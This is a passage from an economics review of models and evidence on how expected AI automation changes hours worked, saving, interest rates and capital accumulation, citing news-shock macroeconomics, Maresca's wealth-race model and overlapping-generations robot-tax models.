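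Whatever the values of η and φ, she works more now if she expects her later income to be lower than her present earnings, and would like to work less if she expects it to be higher. Interest raises this threshold, because money that arrives later is worth less today. With logarithmic utility, she works extra hours unless she expects a later income of at least b(1+r)w. Expected automation might therefore encourage work through the interest rate as well as through lost wages.

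Whether people can cut their hours before automation arrives also depends on the kind of income they expect from it. A shareholder can work less early because she can sell some of her shares or borrow against them, and their price would probably rise as soon as investors expected automation. Someone who expects a generous basic income can't sell the promise, and few banks would lend against it. She has no reason to work longer hours in preparation, but she can't afford to cut them until the payments start.

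Total hours worked before automation depend on how the later income is distributed. Suppose it averages 1.5w per person. If everyone receives the same amount, everyone works 9 per cent less beforehand. If half of the population receives all of it, that half works 27 per cent less, the other half works 26 per cent more, and average hours hardly change. If a tenth of the population receives all of it, average hours rise by 17 per cent. Anticipating automation therefore increases total work most where few people own capital and the rest expect little public support.

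*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models ownership in more detail, with households that differ in wealth and skill. Households can lose wages and still gain from automation through their claims on capital, depending on how much of the profit reaches domestic owners. The paper compares economies that have already adjusted to different degrees of automation, so it doesn't model people changing their hours in anticipation.

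### When automation is only a possibility

Nobody knows when, or whether, machines will do most work. Suppose the worker has no other income, and there is a 50 per cent chance that her later wage is zero and otherwise it stays the same. She then works 19 per cent more now, about three quarters of the increase under certainty. If the chance of a zero wage is only 10 per cent, she still works 9 per cent more. A future without any income is so bad for her that she insures herself against even a small risk of it, and extra work is her only way to do so.

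A modest safety net removes most of this increase in hours. If the worker could count on half of her present earnings after automation, a 10 per cent chance of automation would raise her hours by only 2 per cent. People in countries with strong social insurance would probably react less to the same forecasts about AI.

Workers could also build up the 12 per cent more capital that would cancel the fall in output in Barkan's milder case by working more before automation. With capital's share at one half, working 26 per cent more hours would raise output by 12 per cent. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, workers could build up the extra capital in about three years by investing all the extra output. But they would then own that capital, and would have more reason to stop working once their wages fell.

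This is an upper estimate because many employees cannot choose their hours, and workers who expect dividends or transfers would add less work or none. Some employees who cannot choose their hours could respond only by taking a second job or retiring later.

### Why good news lowers hours in the standard model

Macroeconomists have long studied a related problem, called a news shock, in which people learn of an improvement in technology before it happens. Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier revived the idea in the 2000s, partly because of the American investment boom of the late 1990s. Between 1995 and 2001, analysts raised their forecasts of long-run earnings growth at large US companies from about 11.5 to 17.7 per cent a year. Investment moved with the forecasts, but actual earnings did not.

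Jaimovich and Rebelo (2009) explain in *Can News about the Future Drive the Business Cycle?* why it is surprisingly hard to get such a boom out of a standard growth model. Good news makes people wealthier, so they consume more and work less. Technology and capital have not yet changed, so less work means less output. Consumption takes a larger share of this smaller output, investment falls, and the economy goes into recession.

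The two-period worker behaves the same way. If she learns that her later wage will double, she works 19 per cent less now and 14 per cent more later. Her greater lifetime wealth lowers her hours in both periods, while the higher later wage gives her a reason to postpone work.

News about automation differs from good news about productivity if automation will lower wages. Workers then have a reason to work more now, before wages fall, and their wealth can rise or fall. A worker who owns nothing becomes poorer, which also leads her to work more. A worker who owns a lot of capital becomes richer, which leads her to work less, and in the 3w example this wealth effect is larger. Models of good news about productivity therefore apply to AI only if AI raises wages or if the people who lose wages also own the machines.

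### Preferences and frictions that reverse the result

Jaimovich and Rebelo obtain a boom by changing three parts of the model. The first is how wealth affects the willingness to work. In their version, a person's well-being depends on

C − ψ N^θ X, where X(t) = C(t)^γ X(t−1)^(1−γ)

C is consumption, N is hours, and X scales how much the worker dislikes work. X follows her consumption, so she finds work more unpleasant as she gets richer. The parameter γ determines how quickly X adjusts. With γ = 1 it adjusts at once, a standard assumption in macroeconomics. With γ = 0 it never changes, and hours depend only on the current wage, much as Barkan assumes.

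When γ is between 0 and 1, X closes a fraction γ of its gap to consumption each quarter. At γ = 0.4, almost nine tenths of the adjustment happens within a year. At Jaimovich and Rebelo's main value of 0.001, half of the adjustment takes about 170 years. Such slow adjustment may be harmless in a study of business cycles, but in a model of AI it would amount to assuming that people who become rich from automation hardly ever take more leisure for that reason.

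Weakening the wealth effect only stops hours from falling. If nothing else changes, γ = 0 leaves hours exactly where they were, since the current wage has not moved, and people pay for their extra consumption by investing less. To make hours rise, Jaimovich and Rebelo add two features to production:

- Firms can run their machines harder, at the price of wearing them out faster.
- Changing the level of investment quickly is costly, so firms that will want to invest a lot later start now.

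Investing now makes later investment cheaper, so existing machines become easier to replace and therefore less valuable. Firms then run them harder, which makes an hour of work more productive and raises the wage. People work more in response if the wealth effect is weak enough.

In the main experiment, people learn that productivity will rise permanently by 1 per cent two quarters later. Output, consumption, investment and hours all increase immediately. This boom doesn't require an extreme value of the wealth parameter, γ. Changing one parameter at a time, Jaimovich and Rebelo find a boom with γ as high as 0.65 when the news is about productivity in general, and 0.40 when it is about the technology for making capital goods. The boom also occurs with an elasticity of labour supply as low as 0.11.

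The conditions are much stricter if employment and investment have to rise in both the consumption and the investment sectors, as they usually do in a boom. γ must then be below about 0.006 and the elasticity above 1.67, more than three times the 0.5 in the worker examples. The few estimates of γ that economists have differ.

Hiring and firing costs can also raise hours before a boom. Employers who cannot expand quickly have little reason to let staff go now and rehire them for the boom, so they start hiring early. In the one-sector version, total hours can then rise even with a strong wealth effect. With automation, the same costs could instead reduce employment in advance, since an employer who expects to need fewer people would stop replacing those who leave.

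The model's most important assumption for AI is its Cobb-Douglas production function, in which more capital, or more intensive use of it, always makes workers more productive. If the new capital replaced workers instead, an early investment boom would not raise wages in this way, and people in the model would no longer have that reason to work more.

### Recent models with AI as the news

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, households and firms become convinced that productivity will be much higher in four quarters. Households start spending the extra income they expect before it arrives, and firms invest a little more. Output and inflation rise immediately. Because productivity has not changed yet, the extra output must come from more work or heavier use of machines.

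This is possible because prices and wages adjust slowly. When wages are sticky, workers supply the hours that firms demand at the going rate. Jaimovich and Rebelo point out that the wealth effect on labour supply then plays no role in the short run. People might prefer more leisure, but they work the hours their employers need to meet customer demand.

If the expected productivity gains fail to arrive in the fourth quarter, output and investment growth drop abruptly while inflation stays high. Workers' own expectations can also be wrong. A worker who cuts her hours because she expects to be rich has to make up the lost income if she is wrong, while one who works more because she expects to lose her job has only saved too much if she keeps it.

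Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use a household that follows a continuous version of the timing rule:

growth of hours = φ × (growth of the wage − (r − δ))

They set φ to 0.5 and η to 0.6, so 1 per cent more consumption reduces hours by 0.3 per cent at a given wage. They compare this effect with studies of lottery winners. In their model, AI takes over tasks in existing products and makes it worthwhile to develop new products. A sudden improvement in AI in the model immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a per cent and recover after about seven years.

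These losses come from a delay, not from foresight. Existing products need time to expand after their costs fall, so firms briefly need fewer people. Without that delay, automation would not reduce total hours. In the long run, the change in hours depends on the income effect. If wages and consumption both rose by 10 per cent, hours would rise by about 2 per cent with η = 0.6 and stay the same with η = 1.

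Esposito and Zhang also count the unpaid hours that founders put into new businesses, and these hours depend on the profits founders expect later. This suggests that someone who expects her labour to lose its value could prepare by spending her evenings building a company instead of working overtime and saving the wages. Payroll statistics would miss this extra work. The paper reports that other researchers have found business formation rising by 10 to 20 per cent in industries where AI can help people start a firm, although the greater ease of starting one would explain the rise even if nobody feared losing a job.

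*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, which models AI as a complement to workers, shows the wealth effect. An unexpected improvement in AI raises the return on AI capital by about 0.43 per cent and the wage by about 0.027 per cent, but hours worked fall slightly because households are wealthier. The improvement happens immediately, so households are responding to actual gains rather than to news of future ones.

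Jaimovich and Rebelo assume that people are identical, and Esposito and Zhang assume a single representative household that owns all the firms. Like GATE, both models exclude Maresca's worker, who expects to lose her wage and owns nothing.

### Evidence from past technology news

In US data from 1984 to 2019, employment rose soon after good news about technology. Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025), in *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, look for the kind of shock that best explains productivity over the following ten years. After such a shock, productivity barely moves for the first two or three years, but output, consumption, investment and employment rise almost immediately. The paper attributes the rise in hours to higher wages, which come from new investment. In other US estimates, hours and investment fall at first and recover later, which is closer to the standard model.

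Görtz and his co-authors present their exercise as a thought experiment, because AI has not yet affected productivity enough for them to identify its effects. The exercise describes what would happen if news about AI worked like news about earlier technologies.

Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, use data on AI itself. They classified about 550,000 British patent documents from 1982 onwards as AI or not, and removed the changes in AI patenting that the Bank of England's economic forecasts could explain. An unexpected increase in the remaining AI patenting led to persistently higher output, wages and hours, and lower unemployment. However, productivity also rose within the first three months, so people were partly responding to an improvement that had already begun. Most of these patents also predate systems that could do a large part of anyone's job.

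Uncertainty had the opposite effect on hours. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built an index from newspaper articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together, and separated uncertainty from good news about productivity. After AI uncertainty rose, share prices, hours and wages fell, with smaller and shorter-lived effects on employment and output. This seems to contradict the idea that workers put in extra hours as insurance.

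Wages help show whether a change in hours came from workers or employers. If worried workers offered more hours, hours would rise and wages would tend to fall, whereas if employers wanted less work, both would fall, as they did in Reyes's data. He suggests that firms kept their staff but reduced their hours, and that workers had less bargaining power because they found it harder to judge their prospects elsewhere. Evgenidis and Fasianos found that hours and wages rose together, which suggests that employers wanted more work. In both studies, some workers may have been trying to work more, but a larger change in employers' demand would have hidden this.

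## Saving in anticipation of automation

People can also prepare for automation by changing how much they save. In the two-period example, a worker who expected to lose her wage saved in advance, while one who expected to become rich wanted to borrow. Someone who doesn't know which will happen also has a reason to save. Automation would probably raise the return on capital too, which could push saving in either direction.

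### How a higher return changes saving

Suppose a person works fixed hours, lives for two periods and weighs both equally. She earns y1 now and will have an income of y2 later, and each unit she saves grows to R units. Under the Euler equation, she wants her later consumption to be R^(1/η) times her present consumption. Combining this with her budget gives

present consumption = (y1 + y2/R) / (1 + R^(1/η − 1))

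A higher return on saving, R, affects a worker's saving in three ways. Each unit she saves buys more later, which encourages her to save. She also needs to save less to reach a given standard of living later, which encourages her to spend now. Her future income is also worth less today, which lowers her lifetime wealth and leads her to spend less now. The net effect depends on η, her reluctance to shift consumption over time.

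The table shows how much she saves out of present earnings of 100. In each cell, R rises from 2 to 4. If the periods are 20 years apart, the yearly return rises from about 3.5 to 7.2 per cent.

| Later income | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67 → 80 | 50 → 50 | 41 → 33 |
| 100 | 50 → 75 | 25 → 38 | 12 → 17 |
| 300 | 17 → 65 | −25 → 13 | −46 → −17 |

Expecting to lose her later income makes her save more at every value of η. With η = 2, a higher return makes her save more if she expects to keep her wage, but less if she expects no wage.

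Growth can rise even if households respond to a higher return by saving less. If each unit of capital in the earlier AK example produced twice as much, a household with η = 2 would reduce its saving from 55 to 52.5 per cent of output, but growth would rise from 17 to 37 per cent a year.

### Expected growth, expected extinction and interest rates

Surveys rarely ask people how AI has changed their saving plans, so economists have looked for signs in interest rates. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should want to save less, and that interest rates would have to rise to persuade people to lend. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices reflect what investors know.) Because real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or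 markets were badly wrong.

They later expanded the essay into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Its starting point is the Euler equation turned around:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption. With δ at 1 per cent and η = 1, growth of 1 per cent implies an interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent, their benchmark for transformative AI, implies 31 per cent. At 30 per cent growth, the range of η they consider usual, from 0.5 to 5, gives rates from 16 to 151 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

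Expected extinction has a similar effect because savings are worthless to people who don't survive to spend them. A 10 per cent chance of extinction each year would add about 10.5 percentage points to δ and therefore to the interest rate. Rates would rise whether people expected AI to go very well or very badly.

The change in saving depends on the technology. If output cannot be stored or invested, total saving cannot fall, so the interest rate has to rise until people are content to consume what there is. In an AK economy, the technology fixes the return to capital, so people who want to save less can do so, and growth slows. With diminishing returns to capital, saving falls, capital becomes scarcer and its return rises. Expectations of fast growth would then slow growth in the years before AI arrives.

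Chow and colleagues measure real interest rates directly, using yields on inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Using professional forecasts from 89 countries, they also find that real rates are higher where forecasters expect more growth, and that the two tend to move together. To get closer to cause and effect, they study shocks to growth expectations from new patents, and again find that real rates rise with expected growth.

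This is reasonable evidence about ordinary growth. The main comparison with forecasts excludes cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although the signs reportedly hold when those cases are included. A move to 30 per cent growth is far outside that experience. Interest rates could also have risen because firms wanted to invest more, even if households had not cut their saving.

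*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; last revised July 2026) cites a later version of the paper, dated June 2026 and titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Andrews and Farboodi say this version makes the same central argument and supports it with a cross-country link between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth.

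### Why expected growth might not lower saving

The argument works only if people value extra consumption less as they consume more. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes an objection from Nicholas Decker, who argues that growth also brings better goods, so money might buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then save more as AI approached, and interest rates would fall.

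Better quality alone is probably not enough to support Decker's conclusion. If a television twice as good is worth two old ones, an improvement in quality works like an increase in quantity. Doubling the quality of everything then leaves the value of an extra unit of spending unchanged if η = 1, and halves that value if η = 2. Decker's conclusion would need η below 1, or goods that satisfy wants nothing could satisfy before, which might include a cure for ageing. Chow and colleagues accept that a steady supply of new goods could keep the value of money high, and that expected growth would then not reduce saving.

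They also concede that if people cared only about status, meaning how their consumption compared with the average, a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would not change their reasons to save. Most people do not seem to care only about status, and any weaker concern for it would leave some of the effect on saving in place.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem for the argument. Chow and colleagues show that if growth is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution, the interest rate becomes

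r = δ + ηg − ½ η² × (variance of growth)

The last term represents precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain. They do this because turning out poorer than expected raises the value of an extra unit of consumption by more than turning out equally richer lowers it. With η = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 7 per cent would still leave the interest rate lower if the standard deviation of growth also rose from near zero to more than about 22 percentage points. That is a lot of uncertainty for a whole economy, but not for a worker who might lose her entire wage.

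They also consider economies where people face individual risks that they cannot insure against. In the simplest case, the interest rate is lower by an amount that reflects the risk facing whoever most wants to save. Faster growth still raises the rate if that risk stays the same. But with AI, news of faster growth would often also be news that more people could lose their jobs, so expected growth and risk would change together.

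### Maresca's race for AI labour

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca adds a reason to save that the standard argument leaves out. People in his model expect their wealth when transformative AI arrives to determine how much of the AI workforce they control.

In Maresca's model, the economy before AI arrives is an ordinary Cobb-Douglas one in which productivity grows by 1.8 per cent a year. He treats the invention of AI as a series of breakthroughs of uncertain number and difficulty. He fits the resulting probabilities to two sets of forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more probability on the next few years. Households revise their beliefs each year that AI does not arrive, and the model allows for the possibility that it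 never does.

When AI does arrive, productivity growth jumps to 30 per cent a year for good. AI workers replace all human workers one for one, so the total amount of labour stays the same, but their wages go to whoever controls them. A household's share, relative to the average, is

(its capital / average capital)^λ, divided by the average of this quantity over all households

The parameter λ sets how strongly the AI labour a household receives depends on its wealth. With λ = 0, everyone receives the same amount, as if the government had given each person a replacement for her own labour. With λ = 1, a household with 10 per cent more capital than another receives 10 per cent more AI labour. With λ = 4, it receives 46 per cent more.

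Capital therefore has a second use. The household's condition for saving becomes

m(t) = b × expected value of [(1 + r_k) m(t+1)] + p (λ/k) V

As before, m is the value of a unit of consumption and b is the discount factor. r_k is the return on capital, k is the household's capital, and p is the chance that AI arrives next year. V is the value of all the wages an average share of the AI workforce would ever earn. Without the last term, this is the ordinary Euler equation.

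With λ = 0, only the expectation of growth matters. Households expect to be much richer, so they save less. Saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, as households run down the capital stock to consume more than the economy produces. With λ = 1, they start by saving around 80 per cent of output. Maresca's parameters imply a saving rate of about 29 per cent if nobody expects AI.

Interest rates in the first year also depend heavily on λ:

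| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

High saving normally lowers interest rates, and in Maresca's model the return on capital does fall. But the interest rate on bonds stays high because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If bonds paid no more than capital, every household would borrow to buy capital. The bond rate therefore has to rise until no household wants to do this, and since all households are identical, none of them borrows or lends.

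If all households save the same extra amount to gain a larger share of AI workers, nobody's share changes. Suppose every household has 100 units of capital. One that saved an extra 10 while the others did nothing would have 1.1 times the average and, with λ = 1, 10 per cent more AI workers. But the others face the same choice and also save an extra 10, so the average rises to 110 and each household receives the same share as before. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since all households would be better off if they could agree to save less.

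Their extra saving still adds to the capital stock. At a saving rate of 80 per cent, capital grows by about 9 per cent in the first year and output by 4.5 per cent, compared with output growth of 1.8 per cent without AI expectations. If saving fell to zero, output would grow by only 0.2 per cent. Diminishing returns would gradually reduce the extra growth. The model assumes that extra capital has no effect on when AI arrives, but some of it would probably pay for data centres and chips and bring AI forward, so the race to save might be less wasteful than it looks.

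### How much the race depends on its assumptions

Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects frictions and habits to moderate them. The value of a little more capital is the easiest way to see why they are so high.

With λ = 1, a household that adds 1 per cent to its capital would receive 1 per cent more AI labour, which would raise its consumption by about 1 per cent in every year after AI arrives. Maresca sets η = 1, so a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to a household however rich it is. He also discounts the future by only 1 per cent a year. The total gain over all later years is therefore worth almost a full year of present consumption. If the chance of arrival next year is 1 per cent, the household would give up about 1 per cent of a year's consumption for that chance of the gain.

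Before anyone expects AI, the capital stock is worth about nine and a half years of consumption, so adding 1 per cent to it means giving up about 9.5 per cent of a year's consumption. Each percentage point of probability that AI arrives next year therefore adds around 10 percentage points to the return on capital, through the chance to gain AI labour. Households then save more until consumption is so low that they don't want to cut it further.

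With η = 2, most of this effect disappears. People who are getting richer by up to 30 per cent a year would soon care little about an extra 1 per cent, and the same 1 per cent chance would add only about half a percentage point to the return. Maresca tests four values of λ but keeps η = 1 throughout, although η matters at least as much here.

The allocation rule is also an assumption. Maresca says wealth could give people an advantage through markets or politics, but does not specify the mechanism. If anyone could buy claims on future AI labour, the price of those claims would rise as soon as people expected AI, so early buyers would pay for the advantage in full and ordinary capital would earn no extra reward. The race to save therefore depends on something that people cannot buy at a fair price beforehand, such as political influence, access to private companies or a minimum stake.

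Hours are fixed too, so households can save more only by consuming less. If they could choose their hours, they would also work more, as in the two-period example. With φ = 0.5 and a saving rate held at 80 per cent, a 40-hour week would lengthen to about 61 hours. If saving dropped to zero, as it roughly does with λ = 0, the week would shrink to about 36 hours. Either change in hours would increase the effect of saving on output before AI arrives. A 61-hour week is another sign that the saving rate is unrealistic.

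Finally, the beliefs in the model come from people who follow AI closely. Maresca points out that most households probably expect the economy to carry on much as it is, so they would not join such a race.

### What the average household hides

The households in Maresca's model are all identical, so each loses a worker's wage and gains an owner's income at the same time. As with the single household in GATE, this hides the difference between workers and owners.

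Suppose everyone has an income of 100 now. After automation, half of the population will have 200 and half will have 50. With η = 1, fixed hours, no interest and no discounting, average saving depends on what people know and whether they can borrow:

| Situation | Average saving now |
|---|---|
| One representative household expects 125 | −12.5 |
| Everyone knows who will gain, and gainers can borrow | −12.5 |
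| Everyone knows who will gain, but nobody can borrow | +12.5 |
| Nobody knows who will gain | +8.6 |
| Nobody knows, but a tax will move 30 from gainers to losers | −4.1 |

The first two rows are the same because each person spends half of her lifetime income now, so total spending depends only on total lifetime income. Future owners want to spend 50 more than they earn, and future losers want to save 25. The losers' savings go to the owners, as loans or payment for shares, and add nothing to the capital stock. Inequality alone therefore doesn't make the representative household misleading in this example.

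Uncertainty and limits on borrowing lead people to save more. People who don't know which group they will be in still expect to become 25 per cent richer on average, but they save in case they end up with an income of 50. The representative household faces no such risk, because it always receives both incomes. Insurance or a public promise to share the gains would reduce precautionary saving, and the last row shows that a fairly large tax could turn saving negative. Such a promise would make most people in this example safer, but it would also reduce the funds available to build machines before automation.

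### Models with unequal households

A later paper by Maresca reaches nearly the opposite result about interest rates. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which households differ. Growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors earn on shares over safe bonds, widens from 6 to over 20 per cent.

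This happens because some people live on wages and cannot invest in risky assets. They expect automation to make their labour less valuable, so they save as much as they can in safe assets, which drives down the safe rate. Maresca regards the two papers as opposite ends of the range of theoretical possibilities, according to The Breakdown's newsletter article *AI could send interest rates higher*.

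In both papers, the loss of wages makes people save more. The papers reach different conclusions about interest rates mainly because they differ in which assets people can buy. In the first, everyone can own the capital that brings a claim on AI labour, so nobody holds bonds unless they pay a high rate. In the second, many workers can hold only the safe asset and accept almost any rate on it. An interest rate alone therefore doesn't show whether people are saving more or less.

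In Ricardo Caballero's 2026 model of an AI boom, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, owners also have a reason to save more, because wealthy households save a larger share of what they have as they become richer. When optimism about AI raises share prices, most of the gains go to these households, so total saving rises and interest rates fall. Lower rates then help to support high share prices and more investment. This reverses the usual assumption that people save less when they expect to become richer. There is good evidence that rich households save a larger share of their income, but it is less clear whether they would continue to do so if their wealth multiplied several times.

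Anticipation can also affect which assets people hold. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who fear that AI will displace their consumption and who cannot buy the private AI capital that would gain from it. They buy publicly traded AI shares as a kind of insurance, which pushes up the shares' price. Chen says in the preface that AI agents generated the rest of the paper, so its results need independent checking. The limit on what investors can buy is realistic, since several leading AI companies have spent years raising money privately.

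### What bond markets have done so far

Bond yields have tended to fall when new AI models come out. Andrews and Farboodi look at US government bonds before and after 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier, either after the release or shortly before it. Yields changed little around the other 13.

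Because there are only 30 dates, other news could have had some influence on the results. Andrews and Farboodi still find falls when they leave out any one, two or three releases, but in some of these cases the falls are no longer statistically significant. The evidence is also weaker over longer periods around each release.

If a single representative household with η = 2 set these yields, the average release would have lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. On the first reading, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points over 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi call the figures surprisingly large, and it would be strange for investors to become that much more pessimistic about growth because AI was improving faster than they had expected.

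Inequality between households is a more natural explanation. Faster progress could make workers more anxious to save, as in Maresca's second paper, or make shareholders richer and increase their saving, as in Caballero's. Alternatively, investors may expect growth to improve the government's finances and so consider its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

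The falls in yields are hard to reconcile with the simple version of Chow and colleagues' argument, in which news of faster AI progress should raise yields. But they don't show that total saving has risen, because people may just have moved money into safe bonds from other assets.

Even if people want to save more, the extra saving might not fund any new machines. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) contrasts two standard models of households that save to insure themselves. In Mark Huggett's model, households can only lend to one another, so their total saving is always zero and a stronger desire to save just lowers the interest rate. In Rao Aiyagari's model, firms use households' savings as capital, so a stronger desire to save increases output. If workers buy government bonds and the government spends the money on consumption, the result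 is closer to Huggett's model. It is closer to Aiyagari's if their purchases free other investors' money for data centres and robots.

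## When investment is financed from wages

Workers who fear losing their wages can save more only while they still earn them. If most of the money for new machines came from wages, automation that held down pay would also hold down investment. Growth could then stop even if machines could do every job.

*Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2020) shows how this could happen in an overlapping generations model, in which people live for a few periods and the young save part of their wages for old age.

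### An AK economy that stops growing

Each person in the model works for one period of about 25 years, then retires and spends all her savings. Because utility is logarithmic and she has no earnings in retirement, she saves a share b/(1+b) of her wage whatever the interest rate, where b is her discount factor. Gasteiger and Prettner set b at 0.6, equivalent to discounting the future by 2 per cent a year, so she saves 37.5 per cent of her wage.

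Production combines equipment K with people L and robots P:

Y = A K^a (L + P)^(1−a)

A robot does exactly what a person does, so firms pay the same for either. As in Trammell and Korinek's version, once robots are worth building, savers divide their capital so that equipment and robots earn the same return. This requires a/(1−a) units of equipment for every person or robot, which fixes the wage:

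w = A a^a (1−a)^(1−a)

Each unit of equipment and each robot also earns w, so total output is

Y = w (L + K + P)

This is again AK production with an extra term for human work.

Since capital wears out within a generation, the next generation has only what today's workers save:

next generation's K + P = 0.375 wL

If A and the population are constant, nothing on the right-hand side can grow. Suppose a is one third and A is high enough to make w equal to 3. A unit of savings then becomes 3 units after a generation, a return of about 4.5 per cent a year. Each worker earns 3 and saves 1.125. The next generation has 1.125 units of capital per worker and produces 6.4 units of output per worker. Its wage is still 3, so it also saves 1.125, and output stays at the same level in every later generation.

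In this model, whenever the wage rises above w, savers build robots until it falls back to w. Without robots, more equipment would raise wages, and higher wages would pay for more equipment until diminishing returns set in.

Gasteiger and Prettner also consider people who work for two periods before they retire. In middle age, these people can save out of capital income as well as wages, but growth still stops. They start life with nothing and spend all their capital before they die, so with a constant wage and a constant return, every generation builds up the same amount of capital.

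### The same machines with longer-lived savers

Growth continues if somebody keeps reinvesting the income from capital. The table shows an index of output per worker under different saving rules in the same economy, with w = 3 and 1.125 units of capital per worker at the start.

| Who saves | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, out of wages only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
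| Parents, who leave 37.5% of all their income to their children | 100 | 160 | 227 | 302 | 0.5% |
| A household that lives for ever, with b = 0.6 | 100 | 199 | 377 | 697 | 2.4% |

The wage is 3 throughout. The household that lives forever grows richer because it owns more machines each generation and never retires, so it never has to sell them. Most growth models of automation assume such a household, and Gasteiger and Prettner warn that this seemingly harmless assumption determines whether automation produces growth.

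Gasteiger and Prettner report that bequests do not restore growth, which conflicts with the second row. In one version of their model, parents enjoy giving and leave a fixed share of their income. In another, parents care about their children's well-being, and growth requires them to care more about it than about their own. Both results depend on setting A to one. With a = 1/3, a unit of capital then returns only 0.53 units after a generation, so even a household that lived for ever could not get richer by reinvesting. The first version would also produce lasting growth if capital earned more than about 4 per cent a year. In the second, a return above about 2 per cent would be enough if parents cared equally about their children and themselves. The absence of bequests therefore matters much more than the paper suggests.

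Their other extensions are sounder. In a simulation where robots are imperfect substitutes for people, output per worker still settles at a constant level. If human workers become steadily more productive, output grows at the same rate as their productivity, and automation does not raise that rate.

The saving rule also affects how much output depends on human work. In the first row, if everyone worked 10 per cent less, saving, capital and output would all fall by 10 per cent. In the third row, the same cut would lower output by 5 to 6 per cent and leave its growth rate unchanged.

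### Better machines and poorer generations

Earlier overlapping generations models reached bleaker results. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, 2012) and *Robots Are Us* (Seth Benzell and co-authors, 2015) argue that automation could reduce wages and investment. According to Gasteiger and Prettner, these models show that automation could even leave future generations worse off. In the *Robots Are Us* model, output can fall because collapsing wages reduce saving and the capital stock shrinks. Imas contrasts this model with his own account of falling demand.

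Gasteiger and Prettner's economy behaves in much the same way if its robots improve. If each robot suddenly does the work of two people, and savers can immediately change how much of their capital is in robots, the wage falls by a factor of 2^a.

| Per worker | Before | When robots improve | One generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage, with a = 1/3 | 3.00 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Capital, with a = 1/3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
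| Output, with a = 1/3 | 6.38 | 7.74 | 6.63 |
| Wage, with a = 1/2 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Capital, with a = 1/2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Output, with a = 1/2 | 6.38 | 6.89 | 5.50 |

With a = 1/3, output jumps by 21 per cent when the robots improve, then falls back to 4 per cent above its original level because workers earn less and so save less. People who had already retired gain 59 per cent. Everyone who works after the improvement is worse off over their lifetime, because the higher return on their savings does not make up for the lower wage. With a = 1/2, output ends up 14 per cent below its original level.

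Output falls here only because the capital stock is smaller. People work as much as before, unlike in Barkan's models, where output falls because they work less.

Transfers from retired people to workers could prevent output from falling back. With a = 1/3, if each retired generation paid 0.62 per head to people of working age, workers would have their old income of 3 and save as much as before. Output would stay at its new peak of 7.74, and retired people would still be about 40 per cent better off than before the improvement.

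### Taxing robots

Gasteiger and Prettner examine a related policy, a tax on firms' use of robots, with the revenue going to people of working age. The tax encourages savers to hold more of their capital as equipment and less as robots. More equipment per worker raises wages, so workers can save more.

In a simulation where the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is 2, a low tax on robots raises long-run output per worker, while a high one reduces it by discouraging the use of capital. The tax rate that maximises well-being is 55 per cent of what firms pay to rent a robot. Output still settles at a constant level, because workers' incomes stop rising once the economy has adjusted to the tax.

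The gain in output is only about 0.1 per cent. Robots make up less than 0.5 per cent of the capital stock in the simulation, so we can infer little from this about an economy in which machines do most of the work. In the earlier example, where robots are perfect substitutes and w starts at 3, a 50 per cent tax would raise both the wage and long-run output by about 14 per cent. People who had already retired when the tax began would lose about a quarter of their income.

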